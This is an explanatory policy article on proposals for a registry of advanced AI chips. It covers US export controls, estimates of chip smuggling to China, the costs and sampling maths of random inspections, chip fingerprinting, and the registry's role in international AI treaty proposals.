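# The proposal for a registry of advanced AI chips

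## The enforcement gap that a chip registry was meant to fill

A chip registry is a proposed official record of who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. Owners would have to update it whenever they sold, moved, lost or destroyed a chip. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed it in 2023 to help catch chips smuggled past US export controls. In 2024 a group of researchers proposed an international version for overseeing AI development more generally.

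AI chips are the processors that companies buy by the thousand to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines them as high-end, data-centre-grade chips for AI work, which includes Nvidia's H100 but excludes the processor in a phone. The computing power they supply is called "compute". Manufacturers typically mount eight in a server.

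An entry in the registry could be short. This one, for a single H100, is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chip identifier | H100, serial number 0042-7719 |
| Owner | A cloud company registered in Malaysia |
| Site | A named data centre in Johor |
| Last transfer | 14 March 2025, sale by a distributor in Singapore |

If the registry also kept the earlier entries, they would form a chain of custody, a record of the chip's successive holders from the factory to the end user (the organisation that operates the chip).

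A registry entry covers who owns a chip and where it is, but not who is using it or for what. The owner and the chip can be in different countries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that when China began letting in Nvidia's H200 chips in August 2026, most of the chips that US licences allowed ByteDance and Tencent had to stay outside the mainland. The user can also be someone other than the owner. A Chinese company may rent time on chips that a Malaysian firm owns and keeps in Malaysia, and *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that US rules generally permit this, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. A registry would show nothing amiss in that case. To learn what the chips were computing, a regulator would need reports from inside the data centre, which Sastry and colleagues expect to raise privacy concerns.

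### Why chips and not software

Sastry and colleagues argue that AI hardware is easier for governments to regulate than data, algorithms or skilled people because it has four properties.

Computing power is detectable, at least in large quantities. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud division announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Computing power is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can shut out another user by disconnecting it from the network, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once other people have downloaded the paper. It is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia holds over 90 per cent of the market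 for designing data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip).

Not all of this applies to smuggling. Power draw can reveal a cluster but not a crate of servers. Grunewald and Fist (2025) note in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that buyers can also merge many small orders into one large cluster after the chips have crossed the border. Because production is concentrated, registering every new chip would involve only a handful of firms, but keeping the entries accurate afterwards would depend on a much larger and more obscure set of resellers and buyers.

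### The export controls since October 2022

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department placed controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, which are run by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Chinese firms could still buy the A800 and H800, versions of Nvidia's leading chips that complied with the rules and that Grunewald and Fist estimate performed only 10 to 30 per cent worse. The department closed off these sales by tightening the thresholds in October 2023, and Nvidia then developed the weaker H20 for the Chinese market. The US restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July, after which China itself restricted H20 imports.

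A bigger change came on 8 December 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever cleared for China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and comparable AMD chips from an effective presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Records that a House committee released in November show approvals for more than 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to sell (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

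In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of those chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

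An H200 in a Chinese data centre may therefore be there lawfully or unlawfully, and enforcers can tell which only from its licence and sales history. Licensing files alone are not enough. The House committee's tables, dated May 2026, list each transaction as "Approved, not shipped", and EconoTimes notes that they do not establish whether the chips were later shipped under amended licences or through other countries.

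### Where a chip drops out of sight

Nvidia designs the H100 and has it made outside the United States. It typically sells the chip to a server builder such as Supermicro or Dell. The server may then go to a distributor, a reseller, and finally the end user. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explains to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that each sale is an opportunity for diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow.

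BIS knows most about a chip's first export, because exporters screen their buyers and apply for a licence where the rules require one. It knows much less after that. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where the chips end up. BIS regulations require exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stronger verification by intermediaries.

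Liu reports in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* that an electrical appliance company in eastern China went to a chip broker in Malaysia for 300 servers, each with eight H100s, at a price of $120 million. Grunewald and Fist recount that the broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with its own website and email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to look. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection. Some weeks after the chips arrived, they left for China. A registry entry naming the shell company and the data centre would have matched what an inspector found on the day, because the violation was the next transfer, which nobody intended to report.

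Exporters have little reason to check more closely who ends up with their chips. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, and Grunewald and Fist argue that this rewards a company for doing minimal checks and otherwise knowing as little as possible about the final owners. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it reportedly hesitates to do so.

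BIS also cannot easily look for the chips itself. In 2025 it had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. In 2024 it spent about $55 million on enforcement, less than half of what smugglers probably earned from three reported cases. Chinese law and a US–China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, July 2026), even the $450 million requested for the bureau's next budget would not fully close this resource gap.

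### How many chips smugglers have moved

Chip smuggling appeared small in scale in 2023. Press reports that year mostly turned up tens of chips at a time, and IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, published that October, described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent". In its analysis of late 2023, CNAS likewise suggested that the volume was fairly low and expected larger efforts, which seem to have followed quickly. Industry sources told the policy analyst Gregory Allen that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites eight separate networks that showed journalists evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

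In a June 2025 CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist made the first detailed estimate of how many chips were smuggled in 2024. Their estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of around 140,000. An October 2023 forecast they cite gave a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500.

The smuggling model has two pathways. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries, relabel them as uncontrolled goods and send them to trading companies in China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud providers in South or Southeast Asia as fronts, order large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and reexport some of the chips.

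The estimate for the shell-company pathway multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. *The Wall Street Journal* had found about 70 vendors advertising controlled chips and reached 25 of them, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors. Average sales range from 17 to 1,000 chips a month per vendor. Seventy vendors selling 100 chips a month would move 84,000 a year. The lowest values of both inputs give a total below 8,000 a year, and the highest give 1.8 million. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats this calculation many times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range, and the spread of the results becomes the estimate. Most of the spread comes from sales per vendor, which vary almost sixtyfold, while the vendor count varies fourfold.

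Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese platforms (Baidu Tieba, JD.com and Taobao) and checked the results by hand. They found 132 listings for controlled chips, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. If every listing had the average stock, the total would be about 98,000 chips, close to the figure of about 100,000 that they give for December 2024. The listings are good evidence that a market exists, but Grunewald and Fist rightly call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings will be fakes, and the biggest deals are unlikely to appear on a public marketplace, so the survey is a poor guide to the market's size.

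In October 2026 Tavenner cited an estimate of "over 450,000" chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 together, without naming its source. The best match is Epoch AI's figure of 466,000, from April 2026. A rival candidate is an estimate of 452,000 by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, but that number is in H100-equivalents, a unit that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as a chip's peak operations per second divided by an H100's. In actual chips it comes to about 378,000. Epoch AI sets the estimates side by side:

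| Estimate | Period | Median, in chips | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000 to 388,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1,086,000 |

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. To estimate diversion, it counted the chips in cases alleged by indictments and press investigations, about 157,000 in all, then discounted for false or overstated allegations and scaled up for undetected cases. To estimate resale, it multiplied the number of vendors by sales per vendor, as CNAS had done. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, a figure raised by the many chips that were newer and faster than the H100. That is roughly a third of China's total compute, and the 90 per cent range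 is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

These estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI used CNAS's vendor counts and sales ranges in its resale model, and ChinaTalk based its 2025 figure on CNAS's 2024 one. All of them also start from detected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have seen about a quarter of diversion, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 per cent to 80 per cent. A detection rate of a quarter would make the true total four times the documented one, and a rate of 10 per cent would make it ten times. More indictments would not show how much smuggling there is, because they could result from either more smuggling or better policing.

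A registry would list every chip sold, so that someone could check how many are still where they should be. A rough version of this check has already happened once. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch AI models the number that went to China as anywhere from none to all of the 50,000. Even so, the comparison produced a specific number of unaccounted-for chips and a company to question, which no simulation can do.

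At the low end of Epoch AI's range, most smuggling has already led to an indictment or an investigation, so a federal registry might add little. At the high end, smugglers have brought more AI compute into China than legal imports and domestic production combined. These two situations call for very different spending on enforcement, and BIS cannot currently tell which one it faces. But a registry would help only if its entries were true. Smugglers warned of an inspection have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other equipment, according to reporting that Allen cites. For that reason, CNAS paired its proposed registry with random inspections, and the later Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, provides for checks on where the chips physically are.

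## The 2023 design: a US registry with random inspections

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) made one of the earliest proposals for a chip registry. It was meant to help governments check that nobody had trained a large AI model in breach of agreed rules, rather than to prevent smuggling. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a developer's chips for traces of a forbidden training run, but could miss the evidence if the developer had other chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

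Shavit proposed a "chip owner directory". Monitors would count advanced chips at the factories able to make them, of which there were fewer than two dozen worldwide, and follow the chips through packaging to the first owner. If any went missing on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would report later resales and damage. The random inspections would also test the directory, because an owner who could not produce the chip with the requested serial number might have secretly sold it.

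An essay in the magazine Asterisk presented the idea to general readers the same year. Its author compared the registry with existing registries of fissile material, company shares and cars, and noted that manufacturers already mark AI chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. The author thought a government agency would most likely run the registry, but that an international agency, an industry association or an independent watchdog could also do it.

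Both proposals treated the registry as a first step toward rules on which AI models people could train. In October 2023, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposed using it only to check whether exported chips were still where they should be. Fist and Grunewald looked for measures that BIS could scale up without many more staff and that would work wherever smugglers took the chips.

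### From export licence to inspection

Under the CNAS scheme, BIS would require a licence to export AI chips. It would presume approval, but in return exporters would have to report where the chips went. BIS already requires reports after shipment for certain high-performance computers. Exporters' reports on AI chips would fill a central registry, which the chips' owners would then have to keep up to date.

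Every two weeks, BIS would draw chip IDs at random and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby office of the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's network of trade posts abroad. If a chip was in someone else's data centre, its owner would have to arrange the shipment with the operator. CNAS considered on-site inspection the better check, but chips are small, so shipping them is much cheaper.

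The scheme works only if the deadline is too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China or Russia unnoticed. When IAPS revived the idea in 2026, it suggested a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and a requirement to use an established carrier such as FedEx, to make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

At the office, staff would read the chip's ID with a plug-in scanner, use a high-resolution camera to look for tampering and compare the package receipts with the chip's expected origin. They would send the chip back within a day or two. If a chip never reached the office or failed the check, BIS could investigate the owner, visit the owner's premises or issue a temporary denial order to stop further purchases. It could also investigate the chip's previous owners. This matters because a smuggler can abandon a shell company and register another, whereas the reseller that supplied the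 smuggler probably has a business to protect.

### How many chips BIS would have to inspect

Suppose smugglers have taken N chips out of a registered stock of S. A chip drawn at random has a probability of N/S of being one of them, so the chance that n draws all miss is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. To have a probability p of drawing at least one smuggled chip, BIS must push that chance down to 1 − p. Taking logarithms gives the number of inspections:

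n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

CNAS estimated that about 1 million controlled chips were then outside the United States. It set N at 10,000, enough for a large AI training cluster, and p at 0.9. With one chip in a hundred missing, the required number of inspections is ln(0.1)/ln(0.99), or 229. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, or 18 in each fortnightly draw. When N is a small part of the stock S, the formula is close to 2.3 × S/N, so the number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock. Ten million chips would require about 4,600 inspections a year. CNAS rounds this annual rate to one chip in every 2,000.

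If 10,000 chips had gone missing, the inspections would have had a 90 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. Half a year of inspections that find nothing missing does not make large-scale smuggling 90 per cent unlikely, because the probability also depends on how likely such smuggling was before the inspections.

Smaller losses are harder to find. The appliance company that worked through a Malaysian broker wanted 2,400 chips, and a random sample of 229 chips from a million would have a 42 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Because the chips stay missing, repeated inspections would raise the chance to 89 per cent after two years. By then BIS would be too late to stop the shipment but could still take action against the broker. CNAS's stated ideal was to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. To detect the loss of 100 chips from a million with the same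 confidence, BIS would need about 46,000 inspections a year, more than even the full version of the programme could handle.

The stock is much larger than it was in 2023. Epoch AI's estimates of units sold add up to about 20.7 million AI chips between 2022 and late 2025, or 19.4 million without Huawei's, which a US registry would not cover. These figures count physical chips, not H100-equivalents, and a registry would need an entry for each chip regardless of its speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the underlying estimates have a range of about a factor of two, and they do not subtract retired chips.

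| Stock | Chips | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if half of checks on smuggled chips fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS's estimate of exported controlled chips, 2023 | 1 million | 460 | 920 |
| CNAS's larger future stock | 10 million | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| Nvidia and AMD sales, 2022 to late 2025 | 10.3 million | 4,700 | 9,500 |
| Sales by all the designers Epoch AI tracks except Huawei, 2022 to late 2025 | 19.4 million | 8,900 | 17,900 |

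The bottom row overstates the task as of late 2025, because many of these chips never left the United States, and Google and Amazon have mostly kept the chips they design in their own data centres. Nvidia and AMD sales are a better guide, although they also include domestic sales.

Sales have continued since then. A July 2026 *New York Times* article, quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, put the world total at about 20 million chips, citing Epoch AI. That total looks low compared with the sales figures and may be in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU chips to Google in a single quarter of 2026. Every further million chips in the registry would add about 460 inspections a year.

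BIS could reduce the number of inspections by inspecting trusted companies less often, as CNAS suggested. Epoch AI found that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share of chips was similar, largely exempting them would cut inspections by more than half.

The last column of the table drops the assumption that every inspection of a smuggled chip exposes it. If only a fraction q do, N/S becomes qN/S in the formula. If q is one half, CNAS's original case needs about 460 inspections per half-year instead of 229, which BIS could afford. But if a smuggler could reliably fake the check, q would be close to zero for all of that smuggler's chips, and extra inspections would hardly help.

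Shavit's formula from seven months earlier has the same structure, with q as the chance that a sampled chip still holds a trace of the forbidden training run. It gives a far larger number of inspections, about 232,000 a year for a stock of 10 million chips, because it aims to catch within 30 days a run that might use only about 1,300 chips. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The CNAS design needs a fiftieth as many inspections because it targets a larger group of chips and allows six months for detection.

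### What the programme would cost

CNAS costed a programme with room for 30,000 inspections a year, 1,000 at each of 30 offices. At 500 inspections a year, the bill would be:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| 33 staff at $300,000 each: three in a central office and one in each of 30 offices abroad | $9.9 million |
| Cameras and scanners, replaced every five years | $0.12 million |
| 100 spare chips at $40,000 each, spread over five years | $0.8 million |
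| 500 inspections at $200 each | $0.1 million |
| Total | $10.92 million |

Almost all of this cost is fixed, so 5,000 inspections would cost only $11.82 million. CNAS's figure of $10–12 million for a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips covers the capacity but not the cost of carrying out that many inspections. At $200 each, they would add $6 million, bringing the total to about $16.8 million. With the 8,900 inspections in the bottom row of the earlier table, the programme would cost about $12.6 million.

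The staffing looks generous for a small programme. With 500 inspections a year, each office would receive a chip about once every three weeks and spend perhaps ten minutes examining it. IAPS suggests starting with a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. CNAS also proposed a pilot for under $1 million, which would set up the registry and use some of BIS's existing end-use checks. BIS carried out about 1,000 of these checks in 2021.

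Other cost estimates may be too low. The annual budget has no separate line for running the database, and IAPS expects the offices to need secure storage and staff trained to spot fakes. CNAS checked its total against another BIS programme, which had a budget of $37.6 million for 114 new posts. At that rate, 33 posts would cost $10.9 million, almost exactly the CNAS figure. This supports CNAS's estimated cost per employee, but not its assumption that 33 employees would be enough.

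The main nuisance for chip owners would be removing a working chip from a server. CNAS argued that this would barely disrupt data centres, because they routinely replace broken chips. Nvidia's specification for its A100 chip implies that just under 1 per cent fail each year. Chips in one heavily used supercomputer had failed about five times as often as their specification implied, so CNAS assumed a rate of about 5 per cent. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about 100 a year anyway, and the inspections would add one more.

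Newer data show a much lower replacement rate. IAPS cites a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, or nine in 2,000. One inspection on top of nine replacements would still be a small burden, and BIS could lend the owner a spare chip during the inspection.

### Missing and false entries

A random draw can only pick registered chips. A licence condition would apply only to new exports, so BIS would need some other way to register the chips already abroad. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. A registry of exports would also miss any chip that a smuggler bought in the United States and exported without a licence.

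CNAS introduced another gap by suggesting an exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. A smuggler would need 1,250 of them to collect 10,000 chips. That would take a lot of paperwork for one company, but it would be easier for a network of shell companies buying from different resellers.

False entries are a more serious problem. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, another Washington think tank. Even a registry that recorded chips from the moment they left the factory, as Shavit's would, could have listed those companies as the lawful owners, and only a failed inspection would have exposed them.

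A front company could try to avoid random inspections of its smuggled chips by reporting them as destroyed. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, an owner of 10,000 could report 500 destroyed without looking unusual. At the 0.45 per cent in the newer study, the owner would expect to replace about 45, and 500 would stand out. Shavit proposed investigating any owner who lost a large number of chips, and BIS could ask to see the broken ones.

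The other option is to send a fake. In a 2026 indictment that IAPS describes, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Supermicro conspired to smuggle servers to China and replace them with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Such a replica might fool an inspector who only reads labels, but it should fail when someone plugs it into a scanner. Where there is doubt, IAPS recommends also verifying the chip's identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it. IAPS rates random return requests as highly effective, meaning that state-linked buyers, companies using intermediaries and professional brokers would all find them hard to evade.

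### Reporting by foreign companies

For the registry to stay accurate, foreign resellers would have to report their sales to the US government, for example when a Malaysian reseller sold chips to a Thai data centre. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024), a study for the research group Convergence Analysis, examined whether the US could require such reports. Registering new chips looked easy because it would involve only two or three companies. US arms-export rules also offered a precedent for making American companies report transfers.

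Cheng found no such precedent for sales between two foreign companies. The United States could try to require reporting of these sales by expanding its Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Companies that refused to report could lose access to American suppliers, including for future AI chips. Cheng expected substantial resistance from allies worried about American surveillance and overreach.

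Foreign resellers are already subject to US export law when they handle controlled chips, and IAPS notes that BIS can fine them without another government's consent. But US officials may need the local government's help to get evidence from a foreign company's records or warehouse. A duty to report could therefore be legally sound but difficult to enforce in the countries where resellers divert chips.

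Cheng thought that a president could order BIS to create a registry but could not fund it, and that Congress was too gridlocked in 2024 to pass a law. CNAS had faced the same constraint. Its pilot would fit within BIS's existing budget, but the full programme was part of a request to Congress for about $57 million a year in extra funding.

Cheng expected a registry to do little harm to innovation because it does not itself forbid anything. But it would make later restrictions easier, such as a limit on how much compute one company may have, so a company that opposes such limits has reason to oppose the registry too. Cheng also predicted that smuggling would fall immediately. This is plausible for established resellers, which would have to put false statements on record to smuggle chips, but much less so for a shell company whose owners plan to abandon it after one deal.

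### Tracing chips through their shipping papers

IAPS's 2026 report includes a check that would work without a registry. An auditor, BIS or the exporter's compliance team would pick a random sample of exported chips and trace each one through its paperwork, from the manufacturer to the data centre. They would check that the parties, quantities and destination on the licence matched those on the invoice, purchase order and end-user statement. Then they would use carrier tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving records to check that the chips had travelled as declared. Certifiers use a similar method for sustainable commodities. IAPS thinks that language models could do much of the reading.

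The auditor would reconstruct the chain of custody for a few chips after the fact, instead of every owner keeping it up to date. This would be cheap and would not require access to a data centre. But the trail becomes hard to follow once a foreign company resells the chip, for the same reasons that would make a foreign reporting duty hard to enforce. IAPS therefore limits the method to direct sales by US companies and their overseas subsidiaries, which excludes the resellers involved in much of the smuggling. Smugglers can also forge documents or hide behind layers of companies, and IAPS rates the method's effectiveness as low.

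Paperwork is more useful as preparation for a visit, because an inspector needs to know which chips should be in the building. BIS's licence applications and export filings record what companies have shipped, but they don't show what a site holds now. Foreign data centres that BIS has approved as "validated end users" are an exception, since they must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

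## The 2024 proposal for an international registry, and its place in treaty plans

The US government would struggle to make a Malaysian reseller report its sales to a Thai data centre, but the Malaysian government could require the reports under its own law. An international registry would depend on many governments requiring such reports.

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry of advanced AI chips in about a page of their paper on compute. The 19 authors worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the University of Cambridge and other institutions. Under their scheme, governments would require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report every transfer of a cutting-edge AI chip. Auditors would use a ledger of these reports to detect diversion and determine who was liable. Chip factories, assembly and testing firms, and end users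 such as cloud providers would maintain the chain of custody. Each chip would carry a unique physical identifier from production onward.

Most of these parts come from Shavit and CNAS, but the purpose is wider than catching smugglers. Governments could use the ledger to see how much compute each company or country has, which they would need to know before agreeing on limits.

Sastry and colleagues present the registry as one of twelve ideas for using compute in AI policy, many of which they describe as sketches. They disagree about which of the twelve, if any, would be desirable. They do not settle who would run the registry or what would happen if a country refused to join.

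### Telling one chip from another

A registry entry is useful only if an inspector can match it to a particular chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a determined adversary could defeat basic serial numbers. A cryptographic key stored in the chip is harder to copy, but a well-equipped laboratory that had the chip might extract it.

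Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add a better identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. One idea they mention is a physically unclonable function, which identifies a chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same design. The registry's operator sends the chip a challenge and compares its response with one recorded earlier. The response comes from the chip's physical structure, so there is no stored number to steal.

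Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a way to fingerprint a chip using only software. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the counter's value when its turn comes, which gives its place in the order, and the order varies from chip to chip. Changing a number called the seed changes the conditions of the race and produces a new fingerprint, so an owner cannot simply resend an old answer.

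They rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the register and two as later checks. A single checking run matched the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing. Taking the better match from two runs identified every chip correctly.

The result is promising, but the sample is very small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the paired runs extends down to 98.5 per cent. The CNAS scheme involves 4,600 inspections a year for ten million chips, so an error rate of 1.5 per cent would cause about 70 false alarms a year, which inspectors could probably resolve by repeating the test. But the error rate might rise with millions of chips to tell apart, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet shown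 that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes, or that nobody could fake one by simulating the chip.

The method would also add a step at the factory. Each seed can be used for only one check, so monthly checks over five years would need 60 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, recording them would take about 23 minutes per chip.

Tee and Happel designed the test for remote location checks, in which a server also times the chip's response to limit how far away the chip can be. The program's 2.9-second running time is a problem for these checks, because an owner who made it run 1 per cent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel nearly 3,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. This would not matter if an inspector tested the chip in person.

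### Chips that never enter the ledger

Fingerprints don't help with chips that nobody registers. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after ghost guns, privately made firearms without serial numbers. They think a secret factory is unlikely because advanced chips are so hard to make. Koopmanschap and Barten agree in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), and expect this to remain true for some years. Besides ASML's lithography machines, a secret factory would need high-bandwidth memory, which only three firms produce.

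A known factory could also make more chips than it declares. Sastry and colleagues consider this unlikely too, and suggest that inspectors could put instruments on the production line or look for undeclared purchases of materials.

Both replies concern secret production, and neither covers a company that openly makes AI chips in a country outside the registry. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Huawei sold about 1.3 million AI chips between 2022 and late 2025. Without China's cooperation, an international registry could not make Huawei report them.

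For chips sold before the registry opens, Scher and Thiergart propose that countries declare their data centres and count the AI chips inside, and that inspectors then check a random sample. The few companies that sell AI chips could help find the rest.

Some of the information the registry would need is already public. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could identify the owners of most of the others, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. The registry would also need to record where the chips are, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has located hold just 15 per cent of the stock.

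Old chips would become a smaller share of the total as companies bought new ones, which would be enough for a registry meant to track the largest AI developers. But the million missing chips would still be a problem for a treaty that banned some kinds of AI development.

### Privacy, leaks and power

Sastry and colleagues raise most of the objections to their own idea. One is that a record of people's computing equipment could reveal something about their private activities. To address this, they propose leaving out ordinary computers and small users. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

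They also point out that governments already track many transactions. A US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash must report it to the tax authorities, and a single H100 costs four times that much at the $40,000 CNAS assumed. A chip registry would demand more than the one-time cash report, because owners would have to keep their entries current for years.

A corrupt or oppressive government might misuse the ledger, for instance to find and seize an opponent's chips. Sastry and colleagues propose legal limits on what regulators may ask and whom they may ask, along with protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors within the regulator, public reports and a right to challenge decisions in court. These safeguards are sensible in a country with independent courts but offer much less protection under an oppressive government, where the danger is greatest.

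Leaks are a more practical worry. Cloud companies publish little about where their large data centres are or how much computing power they hold, and a complete list would attract competitors and foreign spies. Sastry and colleagues recommend collecting as little as possible, sending it over secure channels and restricting who can see it. Following this advice would be harder in an international registry, because rival governments would want enough detail to check each other. Military data centres would be especially sensitive, but exempting them would leave a gap in any treaty.

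The last of these objections is that central oversight of compute could concentrate power. Large companies might capture the regulator and turn it against smaller competitors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that countries that import chips may resent the influence that oversight gives to the few countries that produce them. A registry is milder than some other proposals, such as chips that a foreign government could switch off, but it would make later limits on compute easier to impose, as Cheng noted of a US version. Sastry and colleagues would therefore reserve controls on compute for harms too large to put right afterwards and review the list of controlled chips at least once a year.

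Much of this defence depends on covering only industrial-scale computing. Sastry and colleagues cite a 2023 US executive order, which made companies report very large computing clusters, as an example of the right scale. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Later treaty proposals set much lower thresholds, which Koopmanschap and Barten collect. The proposals include *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and others, and a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others, all from 2025. The table converts their thresholds into H100s, counting each chip as about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

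| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (reporting) | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* (licensing) | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1,000 |
| *A Narrow Path* (licensing) | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 100 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and others (monitoring) | 16 H100s | 16 |

Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and would cost $640,000 at the CNAS price, which many universities and small companies could afford. A registry with that threshold would still leave out gamers and office workers, but its supporters could no longer say that it concerns only a few giant firms.

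### Owners, users and better algorithms

Most AI developers rent their chips, so a list of owners would be mostly cloud providers. Sastry and colleagues would also require these companies to check who their customers are and report unusually large use. The providers already have much of the information, because they often bill by the chip-hour. Ansari rates billing and technical records as usable now, but notes that they don't cover companies running their own chips.

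Usage reports would also make leaks more damaging. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with usage data from every large provider would know a great deal about the state of the most advanced AI and would be an unusually attractive target for espionage.

Better algorithms and faster chips would weaken a registry more slowly, since each year developers need fewer chips to reach a given level of AI capability. Sastry and colleagues argue that the most capable models will probably still need very large numbers of chips, so a registry of large holdings would continue to cover the companies that build them. Governments could use the time before other developers caught up to prepare defences.

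This reply is good if the aim is to watch the leading developers, but weaker if the aim is to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, because the number of chips needed to reach that level would keep falling. That helps explain why some treaty proposals start at such low thresholds.

### The registry in treaty proposals

Scher and Thiergart, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. They rate the feasibility of a registry of chip owners and locations as "High" and estimate that governments could design and introduce one in less than a year.

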